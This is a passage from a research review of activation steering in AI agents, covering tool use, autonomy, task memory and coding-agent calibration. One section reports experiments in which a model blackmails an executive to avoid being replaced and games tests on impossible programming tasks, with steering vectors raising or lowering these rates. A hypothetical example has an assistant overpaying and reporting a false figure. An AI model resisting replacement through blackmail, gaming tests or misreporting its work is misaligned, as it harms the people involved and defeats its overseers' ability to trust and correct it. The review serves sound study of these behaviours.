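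Reasoning made this steering more effective. On one test, the vector made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62 per cent of cases where it otherwise would not have when the model reasoned first, but in only 29 per cent when it answered without reasoning. Steering that starts before the reasoning can influence the text that later supports the decision. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. The steered model generated an argument for setting the volume to 100, then did so. The vector had made the model call a tool without supplying a sensible reason to call one.

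Early steering does not always work on reasoning models. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a direction taken from before the reasoning to change yes/no answers in ordinary chat models, but had little success with the one reasoning model they tested. They also steered the answer tokens, so some of the effect in the chat models may have been a direct push on the final word.

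A maze used by Arghal and colleagues could help separate timing from dependence on position. It has two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one, and the agent picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. A researcher could make a vector for "go to the key", move the key to the other route, as in the displaced-object test on robots, and check whether the steered agent went to its new position. Adding the same vector throughout the reasoning in some runs and only at the last 12 tokens in others would show how much timing matters.

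## Tool-using and coding agents

A maze agent chooses among four moves, while an agent that books trips or repairs software has to decide whether to act or ask, which tool to use and when to stop. Each action returns new text, such as a fare or an error message, and the next decision depends on it. Steering could change one of these decisions without changing the others. Researchers have measured the effect of steering at several points, from the first token of a reply to the finished task. A large effect on the first token does not guarantee any effect on the task.

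### Calling a tool or answering in words

An agent's prompt usually describes the available tools and the format for calling them. In Qwen3-8B, every tool call begins with a special marker, so when the model responds without written reasoning, its first token shows whether it has chosen to call a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han et al., 2026) found that a single verb can determine this choice. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function but answered in words when asked to "discuss" the same function.

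They collected 500 pairs of coding requests in which changing the verb had this effect. They computed a difference-of-means vector from 300 pairs at layer 24, at the last token of the prompt, then added or subtracted it at that token only. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed.

| Test | Calls prevented by subtracting | Calls caused by adding |
|---|---|---|
| The other 200 coding pairs | 100 | 100 |
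| Web search, database and email requests | 100 | 100 |
| Requests that only imply a task, such as "Is it true that ...?" | 93.1 | not tested |
| Telecoms support conversations already under way | 36.7 | 70.0 |

The perfect coding scores are partly due to selection, because Gong and colleagues kept only pairs in which the decision depended on the verb. For the search, database and email requests, they also rescaled the vector to suit each kind of task. The support conversations are a harder test, with 5,000 to 16,000 tokens and 16 to 43 tools available to the model. A random vector of equal length changed at most 1.5 per cent of decisions there. But each test covered only one decision within a conversation, and the researchers did not continue the conversations to see whether the customer's problem was solved.

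The vector seems to restore the model's default of calling tools. The average probability of a tool call was 85 per cent with neutral requests and 0.4 per cent with requests that used verbs like "discuss". Removing the formatting instructions from the prompt almost eliminated tool calls. Gong and colleagues conclude that these instructions create a strong tendency to call tools, that verbs like "discuss" suppress it, and that adding the vector cancels the suppression.

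In the trip example, such a vector could make the assistant start a tool call, but the model would have to work out which tool, city and dates to use from the rest of the prompt. If the prompt contains nothing suitable, the model may call a useless tool, as when Esakkiraja and colleagues steered a model into setting the volume for a user who wanted a song.

### Five traits and one tendency

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tried to steer five traits that matter in agents: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (how bold or cautious the agent is) and deference. The model was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about three billion of them for each token.

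Yap wrote pairs of prompts meant to bring out a high or low level of each trait, and trained a linear probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder to tell them apart. The steering vector is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by the probe's weight for that feature:

v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Yap then tested the agent on 50 scenarios in coding, research, communication and data analysis. The agent could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Each scenario lasted at most five turns, and the tools returned replies that Yap had prepared. Yap ran every scenario under one unsteered and 35 steered conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs.

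The unsteered agent mostly asked for help. At a strength of 2, the autonomy vector cut its questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Yap reports the rise as d = 1.01, meaning that the two averages differed by about as much as the typical spread of the scores. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.60 to 1.43, excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The next table shows the agent's behaviour under each of the three vectors that worked, at a strength of 2 for autonomy and deference and 3 for tool use. The deference vector was active only while the model read the prompt.

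| Steering | Tool calls in 50 scenarios | Asking the user (%) | Web search (%) | Running code (%) | Files (%) | Scenarios with no call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 78 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Autonomy | 111 | 5 | 44 | 48 | 3 | 30 |
| Tool use | 213 | 6 | 88 | 5 | under 1 | 26 |
| Deference | 87 | 16 | 63 | 15 | 6 | 46 |

All three vectors made the agent ask fewer questions and act more, although they shifted it toward different tools. For the deference vector, this is the opposite of what the name suggests. Yap built it from prompts about taking instructions literally and not challenging them, and an agent that behaves this way may have less reason to ask questions.

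Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly move the agent's behaviour along a single "agency axis", between acting independently and deferring to the user. The vectors are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.086, so this axis describes behaviour and is not one direction in the agent's activations. However, most of the vectors belong to different layers, which makes the cosines hard to interpret. As with the perpendicular vectors for text, separate directions can have overlapping effects once later layers have processed them.

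The evidence for a shared axis is good for the three vectors in the table and weak for the other two, persistence and risk calibration. Yap scores a run as autonomous if the agent never asks the user anything, so an agent that makes no tool calls also qualifies. By this measure, the persistence and risk calibration vectors raised autonomy more than the autonomy vector did (d = 1.29 against 0.94), but they stopped the questions without replacing them with other actions. At a strength of 5, the autonomy vector also ended all tool calls, which counts as full autonomy under the same measure.

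This experiment gave the agent little opportunity to persist. Yap measured persistence by the number of turns, which was capped at five, and trying again is of limited use when the tools' replies are fixed in advance. The persistence probe was also the weakest of the five, so its failure to steer is only weak evidence that a better vector would fail too.

Steering for risk calibration failed, although its probe separated the prompts as well as the tool-use probe did, at the same layer and from the same sparse autoencoder. Yap treats this as a clear case of a direction that predicts behaviour without causing it, but the probe may instead have learned to recognise how Yap had worded the bold and cautious prompts. Yap contrasts this failure with the tool-use vector, which increased other tool calls by d = 0.39. With 50 scenarios in each condition, that effect is barely distinguishable from zero,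 although the same vector reached d = 0.63 at a lower strength.

Yap did not compare these vectors with a difference of means, and the 35 steered conditions seem to include no random vector. All the results come from one researcher's tests on one model, and none of the measures shows whether the agent finished its task. Steering for autonomy made the agent run code in scenarios where it had asked first without steering, and in some of them asking may have been right. In the trip request, for example, an assistant with this vector might book the flight without being prompted but also pay for one that is over budget.

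### Steering before the reply begins

Yap also varied when the autonomy vector was active. At a strength of 2, adding it at every token raised tool calls other than questions by d = 1.01. Adding it only while the model read the prompt raised them by d = 0.61, and adding it only while the model wrote raised them by d = 0.02. Questions fell from 1.04 to 0.74 per scenario in that last condition, which was well within the range of chance.

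Three-quarters of this model's layers are recurrent, so they carry a running summary of the text instead of attending to each earlier token. Yap concludes that processing the prompt determines whether the model acts, and that the recurrent layers then carry this decision forward. The tool-call experiment suggests a simpler explanation. The state at the last prompt token determines the first token of the reply, so steering that starts with the reply is one step too late to change that token. If the first token already leads towards a question, the vector has to redirect a reply that has already begun. Steering the last prompt token alone would help distinguish the two explanations.

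Late steering has a poor record of changing decisions. In the text grid world, edits made near the end, when most of the reasoning was already written, switched only 3.6 per cent of moves. However, Yap tested steering applied only during writing for autonomy alone, and steering while the model wrote worked well for manners such as politeness. An agent also reads again after every action, so a developer who failed to change one decision would have another chance at the next. The travel assistant, for example, reads a page of fares before it decides whether to pay.

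### Vectors made from past attempts

The traits in Yap's study would apply to any task. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) aim to put experience of particular tasks into a vector. Their main test is ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation where an agent might have to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere.

The method stores activations from the agent's earlier attempts. If the agent has both succeeded and failed at a task, the method contrasts the activations at the ends of the two attempts. If the agent has only failed, the method contrasts activations from the useful steps of an attempt with those from steps that repeated a command or broke the rules of the simulation. For a new task, the method finds the most similar old tasks and combines their contrasts into one vector, which it adds at every token the agent writes.

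The table shows the percentage of household tasks completed. A workflow is a list of steps drawn from past attempts and placed in the prompt.

| Method | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 23.9 | 30.6 | 39.6 |
| One fixed vector for all tasks (better of two kinds) | 26.9 | 29.1 | 49.3 |
| Vector from similar tasks | 31.3 | 40.3 | 56.7 |
| Written workflow | 32.8 | 53.0 | 62.7 |
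| Written workflow and vector | 38.8 | 61.2 | 66.4 |

The vectors helped all three models, even when the prompt included a workflow. The gains on the other benchmarks were mostly smaller. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 46 to 48 in a simulated online shop and from 25 to 26 in simulated science experiments. MiniCPM3-4B improved more in the shop, from 32 to 44. A fixed difference-of-means vector cut Qwen3-8B's shopping score to 21, so a vector that suits one environment can greatly lower scores in another.

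The prompt stated each task and the environment reported the result of each step, so the vector did not have to supply the goal or keep track of progress. It may have supplied something more general than a procedure such as "find it, heat it, put it down", since a contrast between useful steps and repeated commands would discourage repetition in any task. The advantage over fixed vectors suggests that task similarity matters, but Zhao and colleagues' method also differs from those baselines in how it chooses its contrasts.

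A researcher could test whether a vector's benefit is specific to the task by giving the agent a heating task with a vector from cooling tasks. If that vector helped as much as one from heating tasks, the benefit would come from general good habits. To test whether a heating vector can specify the goal, the researcher could remove the instruction from the prompt and see whether the agent still heats something, though a vector averaged over many tasks probably wouldn't specify which object to heat.

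### Repairing software

Some of the longest tests of steering use coding agents, with runs of 10 to more than 200 turns. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from software projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Both benchmarks check the finished work automatically.

*TACT* (Sui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses two problems that develop over long runs. An overthinking agent keeps reasoning about information it already has, while an overacting agent keeps issuing commands without taking in the results. The researchers labelled steps from agents' runs as overthinking, overacting or well calibrated and, for each failure, found a direction leading from calibrated steps to failing ones. These directions ranked a failing step above a calibrated one about 90 per cent of the time.

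During a run, the method pulls the agent's state back when it moves too far along either direction. Across three benchmarks, this raised the average share of tasks solved by 5.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B and 4.8 for a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. It also cut the number of steps by up to 26 per cent.

Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, rebuilt the method from its description and tested it on Qwen3.5-27B. Let z be the state's position along one direction, measured in units of its normal spread, and let k be the limit. In the capping version, any z above k becomes k and any z below −k becomes −k. In the gated version,

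new z = z + λ(capped z − z)

where λ sets how much of the correction to apply. Suppose the limit is 2. A state at 1 stays where it is in both versions. A state at 3 moves to 2 with capping, to 2.5 with gating at λ = 0.5, and to 1.5 with gating at λ = 1.5, which overshoots the limit on purpose.

The size of the push therefore depends on the agent's state even when k and λ are fixed. Luan and colleagues' method also chooses between eight values of k or λ at every turn, by forecasting how close each would bring the state to its normal range. It learns from the outcome of each task too, but this is known only at the end, when it is impossible to tell which of perhaps 200 pushes helped. The method therefore uses the outcome to correct its forecasts only when it happened to keep the same setting throughout the task, and it draws its random numbers in a way that makes this happen often.

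| Method | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.0 | 28.1 |
| Capping, fixed limit | 62.0 | 32.6 |
| Gating, fixed λ | 57.0 | 30.3 |
| Capping, limit chosen once per task | 62.0 | 31.5 |
| Gating, λ chosen once per task | 58.0 | 27.0 |
| Capping, limit chosen every turn | 65.0 | 34.8 |
| Gating, λ chosen every turn | 63.0 | 32.6 |

It is encouraging that a second team got an improvement from the written description alone, but the finer comparisons are less certain. On Terminal-Bench, the agent solved 25 tasks without steering, 29 with a fixed cap and 31 with a cap chosen every turn, and differences this small could easily be chance. Every score on SWE-bench Verified is a whole-number percentage, which would be unlikely with 500 tasks, so the researchers may have run a smaller set. If they used 100 tasks, the gain from fixed capping is seven tasks.

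Luan and colleagues also tried five values of λ on four tasks. The agent solved the easiest task at every value and the hardest at none. It solved a third task only at 1.5, but at that value it failed the fourth, which it solved at three other values. They infer that no single strength suits every task. This is plausible, since investigating further helps with an unfamiliar bug but wastes time once the cause is clear. But each combination has only one result, so ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern.

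These results are the best evidence that steering along a few directions can improve an agent's work on a long task from start to finish. In terms of the grades of control, the directions change a disposition, which improves sustained pursuit of the goal. The agent still learns what to repair from the bug report, and the same directions are used for every bug.

A new user message may help a wandering agent more than steering does. *Modality Matters* (2026) examines 20 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B wandered without finishing problems from SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks. Adding a vector at layer 11 made no detectable difference. Adding one user message when the agent's choice of tools had become repetitive raised the number of runs that finished from 6 to 14. A neutral message worked as well as a request to make a new plan, so the interruption itself seems to have helped. The sample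 is small and another vector might have worked, but these results favor trying a message before a vector.

### Desperation, calm and the choice of means

A disposition can also affect how an agent treats the people it works for. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) made vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, on 100 topics. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, to reduce contamination. They stress that the vectors represent concepts of emotion and do not show that the model feels anything.

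In one test of stated preferences, the model chose between pairs from a list of 64 activities, and the researchers steered it while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If two activities had been equally popular before steering, the model would choose the steered one about 77 per cent of the time with the "blissful" vector and about 15 per cent with the "hostile" one.

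Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a test in which the model worked as an email agent for a fictional company. The model learned from the messages that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. According to Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior*, the rates were 72 per cent with "desperate" and zero with "calm".

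The other test used programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossible time limit, but all the test inputs shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut. A program using the shortcut would pass the tests but fail on other lists. Here too, steering towards "desperate" made cheating more common and steering towards "calm" made it less common. Crypto India Magazine reports that steering towards desperation raised the cheating rate from about 5 to about 70 per cent.

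The model worked out both plans from the emails and the code, and the vector made it more likely to carry them out. The vector could not have contained either plan, because it came from stories about characters in other situations, which had no information about this executive's affair or this flaw in the tests. The same vector also led to blackmail in one setting and to a false solution in the other.

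A modest push can be enough to raise the blackmail rate from 22 to 72 per cent. That change multiplies the odds of blackmail by about nine, from 0.28 (22 to 78) to 2.57 (72 to 28). If the whole decision were a choice between two words, adding 2.2 to the logit of one of them would have the same effect. The actual decision is spread over many sentences of reasoning, and a slight preference in each could add up to the same result.

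The effects of other emotion vectors also show that this kind of steering specifies actions poorly. A moderate amount of the "angry" vector made blackmail more common, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to blackmail with. Someone who wanted the affair exposed could have found the right strength only by trial. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, as though it had removed some hesitation.

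The model's written reasoning did not always show the effect of steering. When steered away from "calm", the model cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When steered toward "desperate", it cheated about as much, but its reasoning sometimes looked orderly and unemotional.

In the trip example, suppose no combination of flight and hotel costs less than 600 euros. The request says to ask before paying. A desperate assistant might pay anyway and report a false figure to Ann, while a calm one might stop and ask. The vector would affect this choice, but the budget, the fares and Ann's address would come from the text.

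These vectors also seem poorly suited to maintaining a goal. Sofroniew and colleagues found that they mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text, not anyone's lasting emotional state. During the programming tasks, activity along the "desperate" vector rose after each failure and fell once the tests passed. Steering keeps that activity artificially high, which pushes the agent towards shortcuts even when its work is going well.

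### What steering for persistence would have to withstand

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Researchers test for it by stating a goal in the system prompt and then letting the agent work in an environment that pulls it towards something else. Some of these tests run for more than 100,000 tokens, at least six times as long as the support conversations in the tool-call experiment. At that length, some unsteered agents keep to their goal almost perfectly and others stray.

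If a persistence vector existed, it would have to work on tool-using and coding agents. A higher number of turns would not be enough evidence, since an agent may take many turns because it is still working on its goal or because it is stuck. The test would have to score the finished work and compare the vector with a random one and with a plain reminder of the goal. The comparison with a reminder matters because a single extra message helped the coding agents that wandered off task so much.

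It would also have to use goals that the model is inclined to resist. In coding tests, agents are much more likely to break an instruction that goes against security or privacy than one that supports them. A vector that helped only with supportive instructions would be strengthening a value the model already has. For the travel assistant, a fair pair of goals might be "always take the cheapest fare" and "always take the most flexible fare", and the same vector would have to improve obedience to both.

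An agent that stays on course by itself may still drift if it has to continue from the transcript of an agent that has already drifted. The transcript contains both the goal at the top and more recent behaviour that departs from it, and the agent could persist with either. A steering vector built from examples of persistence might well strengthen the recent behaviour. For example, if the earlier agent spent forty turns looking at luxury hotels, the steered agent could keep looking at them.

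Capping the assistant axis limited a different kind of drift, in the model's persona during conversation, and the coding method limits two bad habits in much the same way. Both work because the desired range is the same for every task. A goal such as "Lisbon, for under 600 euros" has no range set in advance, and it can change for good reasons. If Bob raises the limit to 700 euros halfway through, the assistant should follow the new limit, and a vector that held it to the old one would cause an error.
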